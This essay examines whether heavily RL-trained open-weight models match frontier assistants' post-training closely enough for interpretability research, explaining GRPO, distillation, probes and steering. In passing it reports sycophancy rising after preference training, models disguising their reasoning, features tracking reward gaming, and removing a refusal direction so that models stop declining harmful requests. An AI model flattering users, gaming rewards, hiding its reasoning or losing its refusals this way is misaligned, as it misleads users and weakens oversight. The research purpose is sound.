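# Do open-weight models trained with heavy reinforcement learning match the post-training of frontier assistants closely enough for interpretability?

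## What post-training is, and why interpretability depends on it

A large language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Post-training is all the training that comes after that, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, writes code and declines some requests. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which patterns inside such a model carry which information, and which of them cause its behaviour.

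Leading assistants such as Claude, GPT and Gemini are closed products, so users can only send them text and get text back. Outside researchers can examine the internals only of open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone may download. Until recently, these models had much lighter post-training than the frontier assistants. Several of them, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, now go through heavy reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores given to its outputs. The closed developers also use this method on a large scale. It is an open question how far this makes open-weight models good stand-ins for the frontier assistants, so that what a researcher finds inside one probably holds inside the other.

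### From base model to assistant

Training a model to predict text produces a "base model", which continues whatever it receives. Nathan Lambert's textbook, The RLHF Book, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush, moved on to the governor of Florida, and then produced what look like scraps of web pages, including a search query and a line about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an openly documented post-trained model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. According to Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, the term "post-training" originated at OpenAI and became widely known with the release of GPT-4 in 2023.

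Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good responses and continue the same next-token training on only those examples, so that the model learns to imitate them. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe others copied, had about 10,000 such examples. Two years later, Tülu 3 had about a million, most of them written by other models. These figures come from Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

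Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one response as better. The common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, so unlike SFT it also gives the model examples of what to avoid. This stage can change more than a model's style, which is what textbooks associate it with. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in Olmo 3 7B, a fully open model, the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with what the user appears to believe) more than doubled after DPO and stayed elevated through the reinforcement learning that followed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, says that developers who care mainly about reasoning or agent work often skip preference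 training.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts at a prompt rather than on responses to copy. In each round, the model makes several attempts, a scorer rates them, and a parameter update makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely. With a verifiable reward, the scorer is a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs a set of tests. Since only the result counts, the model can settle on its own way of getting there, and chains of thought (reasoning text written before the answer) tend to grow longer during this stage. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers chose verifiable rewards for their coding model because every prompt they had could be checked automatically, which avoided the noise of a learned scorer. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that RL produced most of the gains in reasoning and instruction following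 in the open Apertus 1.5 models. It also reports that RL cut the average chat response of the 70-billion-parameter version from 367 tokens to 253, and that DPO afterwards raised it to 495.

Most requests can't be checked automatically. For example, no program can tell whether a letter of condolence is any good. For these requests, developers first train a reward model, a second language model that learns from many comparisons between responses to give any response a single score. They then use RL to raise that score. When the comparisons come from people, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score only approximates what people want, and a model optimized too hard for it gets better at raising the score than at the task, for instance by writing longer answers. So the objective normally subtracts a penalty: average reward − β × KL, where KL measures how far the model's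 output probabilities have moved from their starting values and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open eight-stage recipe, uses this kind of RL in its last stage, for open-ended quality.

Safety data consists of examples, written rules and rewards that teach a model what to refuse and how to handle risk. It is used in the stages above and has no separate algorithm. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, starts with a plain-text list of principles. The model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers, and to produce preference pairs without human labels. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, instead describes the behaviour that training should produce. In *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert describes the constitution as an ingredient of training and the Model Spec as its intended result, and says the two approaches are converging.

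Character training uses the same methods to shape an assistant's stable traits, values and manner. Anthropic made it an explicit stage with Claude 3 in 2024. Amanda Askell, who worked on it there, says the model writes queries related to a chosen trait, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait. Lambert describes character training as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

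### What interpretability researchers measure, and why they need the weights

When a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Language models share the transformer design, in which every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The final total determines the probabilities of the next token. Interpretability looks for features in the activations, which are patterns that represent something a person can name. Much evidence suggests that many features are directions, so the further an activation extends in a feature's direction, the more strongly that feature is present. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) reviews this evidence and the main tools.

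A probe is a small classifier, often plain logistic regression, that a researcher trains to read one chosen property from the activations. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collects results including probes that detect, in particular layers, whether the model's answer is correct. Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, told 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really simple, really boring technique" that works. Because a probe finds only the property it was trained to find, researchers also use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which don't require choosing a property in advance. An SAE learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them, and the researcher then works out what each feature stands for.

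Neither tool shows that a feature causes anything. Steering tests for causation by changing the activations and observing the output (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) averages a model's activations over 32 prompts it ought to decline, then subtracts the average over 32 harmless prompts to get a direction r. Adding r to the activations (x′ = x + αr, where α sets the strength) makes the model refuse more, and removing it (x′ = x − (x·r)r, with r scaled to length one) makes the model refuse less. In 2024, Anthropic amplified a single feature inside Claude and released the resulting version for a day, during which it constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge.

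Model diffing compares two versions of a model, usually before and after fine-tuning. One tool for this, the crosscoder, learns a single dictionary of features for both versions and gives every feature a direction in each. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains that a feature exists only in the chat version if its direction in the base model has zero length. The crosscoder's training objective is biased toward shared features, so it can miss those that post-training added, a problem that *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) discusses.

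How a model acquired a behaviour also affects how easily these tools find it. Researchers often test their methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show some odd or unwanted behaviour. They usually make one with a short round of SFT on a narrow topic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that this leaves traces so plain that the difference in activations reveals the topic. *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues, investigated the suspicion that such models make interpretability look unrealistically easy, and found that success depends strongly on the training method. A researcher who wants to know whether a tool would work on a frontier assistant therefore has reason to consider the assistant's post-training as well as its behaviour.

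All of these tools read or change activations, which requires the weights, or at least a host that runs the model and exposes its internal states. The makers of closed models offer neither. Their interfaces return at most the probabilities of a few likely next tokens, and the Claude and GPT-5 families do not return even those, as Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) note in *Surrogate Fidelity*. Interpretability is therefore done by frontier companies, which work on their own models, and by academic groups, which study small open models and hope the findings generalize. A closed product also bundles the model with hidden prompts and filters, so an outsider who sees a refusal cannot be sure that the model produced it. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that closed models do not suffice for mechanistic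 work and that open-weight models sometimes do, because some questions also require training data, training code or intermediate checkpoints. The Olmo result on sycophancy, for example, required a saved copy of the model from each stage to show that the change happened during DPO. A few developers now publish such copies; the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists one for every major stage.

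### The open chat models of 2023 and 2024

Post-training recipes in those years were short by present standards. InstructGPT had set the pattern of SFT, then a reward model trained on about 33,000 prompts, then RL on about 31,000. Open projects tried to reproduce this with less. In 2023 a widely read paper, *LIMA*, argued that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mostly teaches it which format to answer in. A few thousand examples were enough to raise a model's scores on the chat benchmarks of the time, but Lambert now thinks the paper left casual readers with the wrong lesson. Even Tülu 3, which introduced RL with verifiable rewards under that name in late 2024, used it on only about 10,000 prompts. Some models of the period had heavier post-training (Meta documented five rounds of RLHF for Llama 2), but most of those that outsiders could download and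 study were lightly post-trained. In November 2026, Lambert (2026) wrote in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* that post-training had gone in 18 months from "a fairly lightweight process" to the core lever of progress at the frontier.

This made interpretability findings on open chat models easy to dismiss. A critic could accept that a feature or direction existed in a 2023 Llama or Qwen model and still deny that it was much evidence about Claude or GPT, arguing that the closed developers had trained their models for more rounds, with more data and much more RL. Outsiders could not check the comparison because the companies did not release the full details of their training.

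Researchers also still use older models. Joad and colleagues published in 2026 but ran their experiments on Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen-7B-Chat, all from 2023 or 2024. One reason to use older models is that SAEs take a lot of work to train, and each fits only the model it was trained on. Google has released a set for Gemma 2, and others exist for Llama. The team found none for the exact Qwen model, so they left it out of the SAE analysis.

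### Three things that "closing the gap" can mean

The claim that open-weight models have closed the gap with frontier assistants may mean that both groups are trained in similar ways, with the same stages in similar amounts and with similar data and rewards. It may mean that they behave similarly, giving similar answers, solving similar problems and declining similar requests. Or it may mean that they produce those answers through similar mechanisms, that is, similar features and circuits (small sets of components that together do a job). Carrying an interpretability finding from one model to another requires similar mechanisms. Evidence of similar training or behaviour is much easier to get, but it doesn't guarantee that the mechanisms are similar.

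Two assistants asked "Where can I buy steroids?" may both reply that they can't help, one because it has classed the request as harmful and the other because it has classed it as beyond its abilities, like a question about what the local pharmacy has in stock. Joad and colleagues found such internal differences. They computed a refusal direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, which ranged from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle, and some pairs were close to 0. Yet steering along any of them raised the refusal rate in nearly the same way, so counting refusals could not have distinguished them.

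Removing a direction did distinguish the two kinds of refusal. Without the safety direction, the models largely stopped refusing on safety grounds but still turned down roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the incomplete or unsupported requests. On the steroid question, the same intervention would probably change the first assistant's answer and might well leave the second's unchanged. This may be because, according to the SAE analysis, a core set of features is active in all kinds of refusal while others are more specialised. Using matched prompts, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly finds a shared commitment to refuse that takes a different form for each type. Both studies show that the same outward refusal can have several internal sources, but because they examined models individually, they don't show how often two assistants differ in this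 way.

Even two assistants trained with exactly the same recipe and examples could work differently inside, because different random numbers would set their starting weights. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, studied five small GPT-2-type language models that shared a recipe and differed only in the random seed. Each model was at least 98.9 per cent accurate at choosing which of the people named in a sentence should come next. The team then looked for the smallest set of attention heads (the components that move information between words) that carried the answer. At a strict threshold, some models needed two heads and others three. The result calls for some caution, because the count can jump when a set of heads only just clears or misses the threshold. In one model it went from two to three and back late in training while accuracy held steady. GPT-2 is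 also tiny next to a modern assistant, and picking the right name is much simpler than refusing. But Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, had already found a starker difference in networks that learned modular addition (sums that wrap around, as on a clock face). Small changes in settings or starting weights led those networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms for the same sums.

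## Three answers: closed, narrowed, or not decided by recipes

Researchers disagree about whether open-weight models can now stand in for frontier assistants. One group of safety researchers says the remaining gap is small and that their colleagues should take advantage of this while it lasts. Nathan Lambert, who has trained several of the leading fully open models, thinks the gap is real and that rising costs may widen it again. A third view, common among people who test interpretability methods, is that comparing training recipes can't settle the question.

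These people were mostly not arguing with each other, and few had interpretability in mind. Someone could believe that Kimi K3's post-training is close to Claude's and still think nobody should assume the two models share features.

### The gap is small enough to use

Several AI safety researchers made the optimistic case in late 2025, after comparing what the developers of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and similar models had published about their training. They wanted to know which training practices make a chain of thought a reliable guide to what a model is doing. Two years earlier, it was unclear whether outsiders would ever learn much about how such models were trained. By 2025 the open developers were describing their training in some detail, and most reported imitation of long chains of thought, then RL with verifiable rewards, then training on general requests. The researchers judged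 that little separated the frontier companies from the open developers, and they urged the safety community to use the opportunity.

Published training recipes help researchers trace causes. Claude models differ a good deal in how well they can disguise their reasoning when a prompt tells them to, and outsiders can measure the difference but only guess at the reason. With open models, a researcher can run one study on several models whose training differs in known ways. If one developer used a reward model to score the chain of thought and another didn't, the researcher can check whether the models' chains of thought, or their activations, differ accordingly.

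Open developers also leave out a lot, which weakens the case that the gap is small. Many don't say whether the reward model scored the chain of thought or only the final answer, a detail researchers need for this kind of study. Closed companies publish even less, so the case rests on broad similarities in training methods and on similar performance.

*On Kimi K3*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, offers a second piece of support. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the largest open model up to that point, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Mowshowitz put it at least four months behind the closed frontier, and his median guess was six months, "with the post-training closer and the pre-training farther out". He was writing before Moonshot had released the weights, when few people had tried the model, and he warned that his error bars were wider than usual.

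His remark about post-training ranks two lags, so it doesn't support the view that the gap has closed. In the same piece, he criticised Axios for announcing that China had erased America's lead. He thought that K3 did better on benchmarks than it would in practice, and that its size explained many of its gains. He also thought that Moonshot had partly distilled it from Claude, though he called this nowhere near the whole story.

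Lambert offers better evidence that the recipes have the same structure. In a talk at Cornell in November 2026, he said that recipes had changed that year, and that developers now train a set of specialist models, each for one domain, and distil them into a single final model. Xiaomi introduced the method with MiMo-V2-Flash, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra also use it. Lambert says the latest GPT models do too, though he gives no citation. If he is right, an open developer published a recipe whose main idea is also used in a leading closed assistant.

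How small the gap needs to be also depends on what a researcher wants to claim. Michaelov and colleagues separate existence proofs, which show that some system can do a thing, from claims about how a particular model works. If a team finds a feature in DeepSeek-R1 that tracks whether the model is about to game its reward, that shows heavy RL can leave such a feature behind, and the team can say so without knowing anything about GPT. The team would need much more evidence to claim that GPT contains the feature. I suspect much of the optimism comes from people who mostly want existence proofs, for which the open models are already good enough.

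### The gap narrowed and may be reopening

Lambert's worry is the cost of post-training. He told the Cornell audience that complete post-training at the frontier is "rapidly becoming less accessible due to resource requirements", and compared the situation to pretraining in early 2023. He said the problem could be solved with a lot of funding and commitment. He has an interest in this because he runs Trillium Labs, a new nonprofit devoted to post-training. But he isn't alone in thinking that costs are rising. An outside estimate he cites says post-training and RL now take more than half of the compute at Anthropic and OpenAI.

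He also thinks that a university group will underestimate the cost of frontier RL if it scales up the costs of its own small experiments. Frontier runs use tasks that last for hours or days, long contexts that fill up memory, and other language models as graders, and a modest academic run has little of any of these.

An interpretability researcher who only wants to study a finished model depends on some well-funded company continuing to release one, and so far Moonshot, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and others have done so. A researcher who wants to know what a training stage did has to train the model again without that stage, or with a different amount of it, and Lambert expects this kind of work to become unaffordable. Open-weight models could therefore keep pace with closed ones while outsiders lose the ability to experiment on the recipe.

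His other complaint is that the public literature has large holes. Ten days after the talk, Lambert listed six questions that he considers vastly underexplored. Three of them bear directly on the recipe gap:

- character training, and what it does to safety and trust;
- how to build open RL environments (the tasks and scorers that RL runs on) at scale;
- how the results of RL change as developers spend more on it.

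This list covers what researchers haven't published, and open-weight developers such as Moonshot or Alibaba may do plenty of character training without writing it up. But an interpretability researcher is in much the same position either way, because she can't tell whether a model's character came from a deliberate training stage, from distillation, or from whatever was in the pretraining text.

Lack of funding only partly explains the gap. Lambert (2025), in *Opening the black box of character training*, said that companies use character training extensively but that clean public recipes and evaluations had been missing. He had advised a student, Sharan Maiya, on a project to supply such a recipe, and the team released its models, data and code. They found that it is easy to train a personality into a model but hard to produce data that matches what the trainer intended. So outsiders can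 learn the technique fairly cheaply, but they can't learn which traits Anthropic or OpenAI chose or what examples they wrote, however much they spend.

Lambert sees an important role for open models. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), he describes perpetual catch-up as the current equilibrium, but argues that treating the gap as a single distance hides which capabilities open models cover. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he called it overblown to claim that self-improving AI will give closed companies an unassailable lead. He told Turing Post, another AI newsletter, that he didn't believe open models would ever catch up, but that this was the wrong way to think about them because they will be the engine of the next ten years of AI research. On this view, a researcher should study open models because she can do things with them that no company would allow, whether or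 not they match Claude.

There is some evidence that the gap is wider on safety than on capability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* covered an evaluation that put GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, only a few months behind the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models on capability but far behind on safety. Z.ai may have done less safety training, or done it differently. But if the evaluators tested the closed products as sold, some of the difference may come from the filters around those models. Comparing behaviour can't separate these explanations, and only a difference in training would be a reason to expect different internals.

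### Likeness of recipe cannot answer the question

Both views so far assume that if the recipes did match, findings would carry over. Several groups of researchers doubt this.

Chlenski and colleagues at Meta ask how well a measurement on an open model, which they call the surrogate, predicts the same measurement on a closed model, the target. They first check whether the two models lean towards the same answers, and about as strongly. Then they delete a sentence from the prompt and check whether the answer shifts by a similar amount in both. Where they have the weights of both models, they also compare how the internals respond. They report that models that give the same answer often differ in which part of the prompt led to it, and they conclude that researchers should measure a surrogate's validity rather than assume it. They warn that if findings transfer badly, work on open models "may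 be telling us less than we think" about the models that most need explaining.

The method compares how the models' behavior changes when the prompt changes, so it requires no information about their training, such as how much RL went into GPT-4o. This is an advantage over arguing about recipes. But the method covers only questions with a few fixed answers, such as yes or no. It also requires token probabilities, which rules out Claude and GPT-5, the assistants that readers of an open-model study in 2026 are most likely to ask about.

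Szablewski and colleagues gave many small models the same odd habit at about the same strength, but varied the training. How easily their tools could expose the habit depended strongly on how they produced the data and which base model they used, as well as on the training method. They therefore urge caution about generalising from any single training method. Their results suggest that a matching list of training stages is weak evidence that an open and a closed assistant have closely matching post-training, because the details of each stage matter too.

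However, the models had only about a billion parameters, the habits were harmless ones such as a fondness for Italian food, and the team did not use RL to instill any of them. The team notes that habits acquired through RL with verifiable rewards may look qualitatively different inside the model. The finding is therefore a warning about training recipes in general, but it doesn't show how much heavy RL adds to the problem.

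Michaelov and colleagues note that a model's internal state can change abruptly and unpredictably even when a developer only adds more pretraining text from similar sources. Closed products also change while keeping the same name. Between March and June 2023, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60 per cent, and OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions. Presumably OpenAI's approach to training hadn't changed much in three months. If two versions from one company can differ that much in behaviour, a claim that a model is "close to GPT" needs a date, and models trained with the same recipe may still differ.

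Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, give a reason to doubt that internals vary at random and that no comparison is worth making. They think much of the variation between model organisms is a side effect of training hard on one narrow behaviour, which can damage a model's general abilities. Their clearest example is a set of small models that earlier researchers had trained to answer yes or no to questions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a hidden rule. When asked to explain a decision, one of these models gives no reason.

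Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models with DPO instead of SFT, keeping each hidden rule the same. The originals had reached only 86 per cent of the base model's score on a chat benchmark and 47 per cent on a measure of how natural their chains of thought looked. Retraining recovered much of both losses. They then ran nine interpretability tools on the old and new versions. The logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into predicted words, improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most.

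So tests that need no access to a model's internals can partly predict how readable it will be. The team's measures accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how much the logit lens improved. They also compared each model with its own base model, and nobody outside Anthropic has Claude's base model. Their work supports a modest version of the third view, that a list of training stages is a poor guide to the internals but some other outside checks are better than nothing.

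### Four questions that divide them

Lambert's concern about cost matters for interpretability only if a model given ten times as much RL ends up different inside, as well as more capable. One reason to doubt that it would be different inside is that pretraining corrects the model at every token, whereas an RL attempt thousands of tokens long may earn a single score. Compute figures would then exaggerate how much RL shapes a model. However, training uses that one score to adjust the probability of every token in the attempt, and recent models write code much better than we would expect from imitating human text.

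Whether open models are close enough depends partly on what RL changes inside a model. If RL mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, features found in a moderately trained open model should still be there after more RL. The comparison would then depend more on pretraining, where Mowshowitz thought Kimi K3 was further behind. If RL builds new mechanisms, open models need to be close to frontier assistants in RL, and the worry about funding becomes much more serious.

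Whether safety training and character training affect the mechanisms that researchers study probably depends on the topic. Researchers can most likely ignore both when studying how a model adds two numbers, but not when studying refusal, flattery or how a model describes itself. These last three topics are also the ones with the least public information.

The answer also depends on whether models that behave alike work alike internally. If they do, researchers could compare an open model's outputs with Claude's and ignore training recipes, and the closed companies' secrecy would hinder interpretability very little. If they don't, even having Anthropic's full recipe wouldn't be enough, and researchers would have to test each finding on the closed model.

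## How the open models are post-trained, from DeepSeek-R1 to the models of 2026

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 with an account of how it trained the model, and most open-weight developers have since borrowed from that account. R1 is now old, as are Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which followed later that year. Their recipes are still the best place to learn the stages of post-training, because the developers of newer models have mostly rearranged the same parts.

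In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Nathan Lambert and Timbers, who worked together on the fully open Olmo models, sort the recipes since 2022 into a few types. The two most recent began with R1 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. The difference matters to anyone who studies the weights, because the released R1 went through RL itself, while developers who follow MiMo run much of their RL on specialist models that they then distil into the model they release.

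### The four stages of DeepSeek-R1

R1 grew out of an experiment called R1-Zero, in which DeepSeek applied RL to the base model of its earlier DeepSeek-V3 with no SFT beforehand. The chains of thought grew longer during training and the answers improved, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages partway through. DeepSeek published R1-Zero's weights, though it used the model mainly as a source of reasoning examples for the full R1 run.

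The full run began with a "cold start", a round of SFT on long chains of thought. DeepSeek made the examples by processing and filtering R1-Zero's outputs until they were readable. RL then started from a model that already reasoned at length in a readable form.

The second stage was RL with verifiable rewards on problems in mathematics, coding and similar fields. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping its chain of thought in one language, so training shaped the reasoning text as well as the final answer.

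In the third stage, DeepSeek used rejection sampling, which means generating many responses, discarding the ones that fail some test, and training on the rest. It removed chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. It used a language model to judge some of the outputs, added examples of general requests, and ran SFT on the full set of about 800,000 examples.

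The last stage was RL on a mixture of reasoning problems and general requests. Rules scored the reasoning problems for accuracy and format, and reward models scored the general requests for helpfulness and harmlessness.

DeepSeek's description of the third stage leaves unclear which weights it started from. It describes the stage as fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3-Base, which, taken literally, means that DeepSeek discarded the second-stage weights and returned to the base model. In that case, the base model learned the results of the reasoning RL by imitating text, and only the last stage's RL acted directly on the weights that became R1. If DeepSeek instead continued from the second-stage model, R1 contains the direct effects of both rounds of RL. A researcher who compares R1 with its base model and attributes the differences to reasoning RL needs to know which happened, because under the literal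 reading many of those differences could come from SFT.

DeepSeek made the smaller models that carry R1's name by running SFT on six Llama and Qwen models, using text that R1 had written and no RL. Interpretability papers on reasoning models often use these "distilled" versions because they fit on ordinary research hardware. A feature found in one of them is evidence about what a model learns by copying an RL-trained model, so it is only indirect evidence about what RL does.

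### How GRPO turns scores into an update

A score is only useful for training if the developer knows whether it is better or worse than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a second network to predict the expected score, which takes additional memory and compute. In 2024, DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses less memory and compute, for its mathematics model DeepSeekMath, and later used it for R1. GRPO has the model attempt the same prompt several times and uses the average score of those attempts as the expected score.

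Each attempt i gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Here r_i is the score of attempt i. Suppose the model tries a problem four times and a program scores the attempts 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5. Each score is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes every token in the first and fourth attempts more likely, and every token in the other two less likely.

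With scores of 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The one success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58, so a rare success pushes the model harder than a common one. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Developers therefore care about how difficult their problems are. Timbers recalls that Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, filtered its problems by difficulty for GLM-5 and fed them to the model in a planned order.

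GRPO also limits how far one update can go. For each token, it computes a ratio ρ, the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the attempt. The objective for that token is

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" forces ρ into the stated range. Take ε = 0.2. If a token comes from a successful attempt with A = +1 and the update has already raised its probability by 30 per cent, ρ is 1.3, but the objective counts only 1.2, so there is no gain from raising it further. For a failed attempt the same limit applies in the other direction. DeepSeekMath's version then subtracts the same KL penalty as RLHF.

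All the tokens in an attempt share one advantage. If the model makes a false step and still reaches the right answer, the update reinforces the false step along with everything else. Over many problems, habits that tend to produce right answers should prevail, but the formula doesn't require the chain of thought to be sound or to reflect how the model got its answer.

### Qwen3 and Kimi K2

Alibaba also post-trained Qwen3, released in April 2025, in four stages. For the cold start, it removed examples in which the reasoning looked like guesswork, contradicted the final answer or made no sense. The second stage was RL on difficult problems with checkable answers. This stage plausibly used most of the post-training compute, although Alibaba published few details about it.

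The third stage was another round of SFT, which Alibaba calls thinking mode fusion. It taught the model to answer with or without a chain of thought, depending on an instruction in the prompt. The fourth stage was RL on about 20 kinds of task, covering following instructions, using tools and matching people's preferences.

R1 and Qwen3 both went through SFT, RL, a second round of SFT and more RL, but the second round of SFT served a different purpose in each. DeepSeek used it to combine good reasoning gathered from the previous stage with general skills, while Alibaba used it to install a switch between answering with and without long reasoning. A researcher who found a direction in Qwen3 that controls whether the model reasons at length would have good grounds to trace it to that stage, but much weaker grounds to expect it in R1. DeepSeek didn't add a similar switch until V3.1, in August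 2025. According to Lambert, everybody who has merged the two modes into one model describes the training as hell.

As with R1, the sizes that are convenient to study were trained differently. Alibaba put its largest Qwen3 models through the four stages, but trained most of the smaller ones, including the 14-billion-parameter version, by distillation from larger models. So a research group might choose Qwen3 for its heavy RL and end up studying a model that got much of the effect of that RL through distillation.

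Moonshot instead wanted Kimi K2, released in July 2025, to be a good agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools and reacting to the results. *Kimi K2* (2025) highlights a large pipeline for generating synthetic examples of tool use and a joint RL stage in which the model learned by interacting with both real and synthetic environments. SFT came before RL and included examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. The RL included feedback from an AI judge as well as checkable results.

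Moonshot also penalised long reasoning heavily during RL, so K2 writes at most about a paragraph before it answers. This makes K2 a useful comparison with R1 for interpretability, because both went through large-scale RL in the same year but R1 learned to reason at great length. A claim about what "heavy RL" does to a model should hold for both, or be explicitly limited to one of them.

*Kimi K2.5* (Moonshot, early 2026) describes a model that handles both text and images, but its SFT data contained no images, an approach Moonshot calls "zero-vision SFT". The model was trained on images in pretraining and again in a joint RL stage that covered coding, vision, reasoning and agent tasks.

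### From one model to a set of specialists

Z.ai, then known as Zhipu AI, built GLM-4.5 in mid-2025 by making three copies of one starting model and using RL to train one for reasoning, one for general chat and one for agent tasks. It then distilled the three into a single model.

The reasoning expert was trained on mathematics and similar problems, and the agent expert on tool use, perhaps with different pressure on their chains of thought. The merged model may therefore reason in noticeably different styles depending on the task. A chain-of-thought study that tests only mathematics problems could miss what a model writes while acting as an agent, which is the behaviour safety researchers care most about.

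DeepSeek moved in the same direction with V3.2, released in December 2025. It trained six specialist models with RL, used their outputs as SFT data for one general model, and then trained that model with a single GRPO run across all the domains. At this point the released model still had a large RL stage of its own.

Xiaomi changed the merging step with MiMo-V2-Flash, whose paper appeared in January 2026. Its method is multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). A "teacher" is a specialist model and the "student" is the general model that the developer will release. The method has three steps:

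1. The developer trains a teacher for each domain, usually with SFT and then RL. Xiaomi had about six, including teachers for mathematics, coding, search and safety.
2. The student attempts a prompt and writes its own response. The system sends that response to the teacher for the relevant domain.
3. At every token, the system compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the possible next tokens, and adjusts the student to bring them closer.

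The gap at each token is the reverse KL divergence, which is the sum, over the possible next tokens v, of

p_student(v) × log(p_student(v) / p_teacher(v))

Suppose only two words could come next in a proof, "so" and "but". The student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the sum is 0.8 × log 4 + 0.2 × log 0.25, or about 0.83. If training moves the student to 0.5 and 0.5, the sum falls to about 0.22, and it reaches zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Because each term is weighted by the student's own probability, the penalty is largest where the student gives high probability to a word that the teacher gives almost none. The penalty is much smaller when the student gives little probability to one of the words that the teacher rates as likely.

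"On-policy" means that the student is trained on text it generated itself. In ordinary distillation, the student learns to copy the teacher's finished text, so it isn't trained on what to do after its own mistakes. With MOPD, the teacher's guidance covers the situations that come up in the student's own text.

MOPD resembles RL in that the model samples its own attempts and learns from them. Timbers, discussing how to implement it with colleagues, says a team can reuse its existing RL system and change only the part that computes the update. But GRPO gives one number for a whole attempt, based on whether it succeeded, while MOPD gives a target for every token, based on what the teacher would have written, right or wrong. A developer can combine the two, but the plain version of MOPD doesn't check the student's answers during the merge. Only the teachers' answers were checked, earlier, during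 their own RL.

Lambert gives three reasons why developers adopted it. RL had become expensive, and training one model on mathematics, coding and agent tasks together eventually makes it worse at one as it gets better at another. Separate specialists are also easier for a large company to organise, since each team can work on its own domain without waiting for the others. And on-policy distillation had matured over the previous year as researchers learned a lot more about it.

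NVIDIA merged more than ten teachers into Nemotron 3 Ultra in two rounds, but teachers from substantially different training pipelines did not combine well. NVIDIA hypothesizes that a teacher and a student with different SFT data learn to reason in different ways. The student's attempts would then be unlike the teacher's own, making the teacher's probabilities a poor guide for the student. NVIDIA says the problem arose because it developed the teachers and the student in parallel.

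NVIDIA also measured how much of each teacher's skill the student recovered. In a hypothetical example, if the student scores 60 on a benchmark before the merge and 75 after it, and the teacher scores 80, the student has recovered 15 of a possible 20 points, or 75 per cent. Timbers looked through the results and concluded that a significant, though not huge, gap usually remained. So the merged model doesn't match its teachers even on benchmark scores, which are the easiest thing to match.

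The main problem for interpretability here is access. With R1, an outsider can at least compare a base model with a model that went through RL. With an MOPD model, the outsider has the student but not the teachers, which are the models trained with RL. Lambert and Timbers both want NVIDIA to release its teachers and the student's intermediate versions so that others can study the merge from its starting point. Without them, model diffing can show how the student differs from its base but can't separate what RL taught the teachers from what was lost or altered in the transfer to the student.

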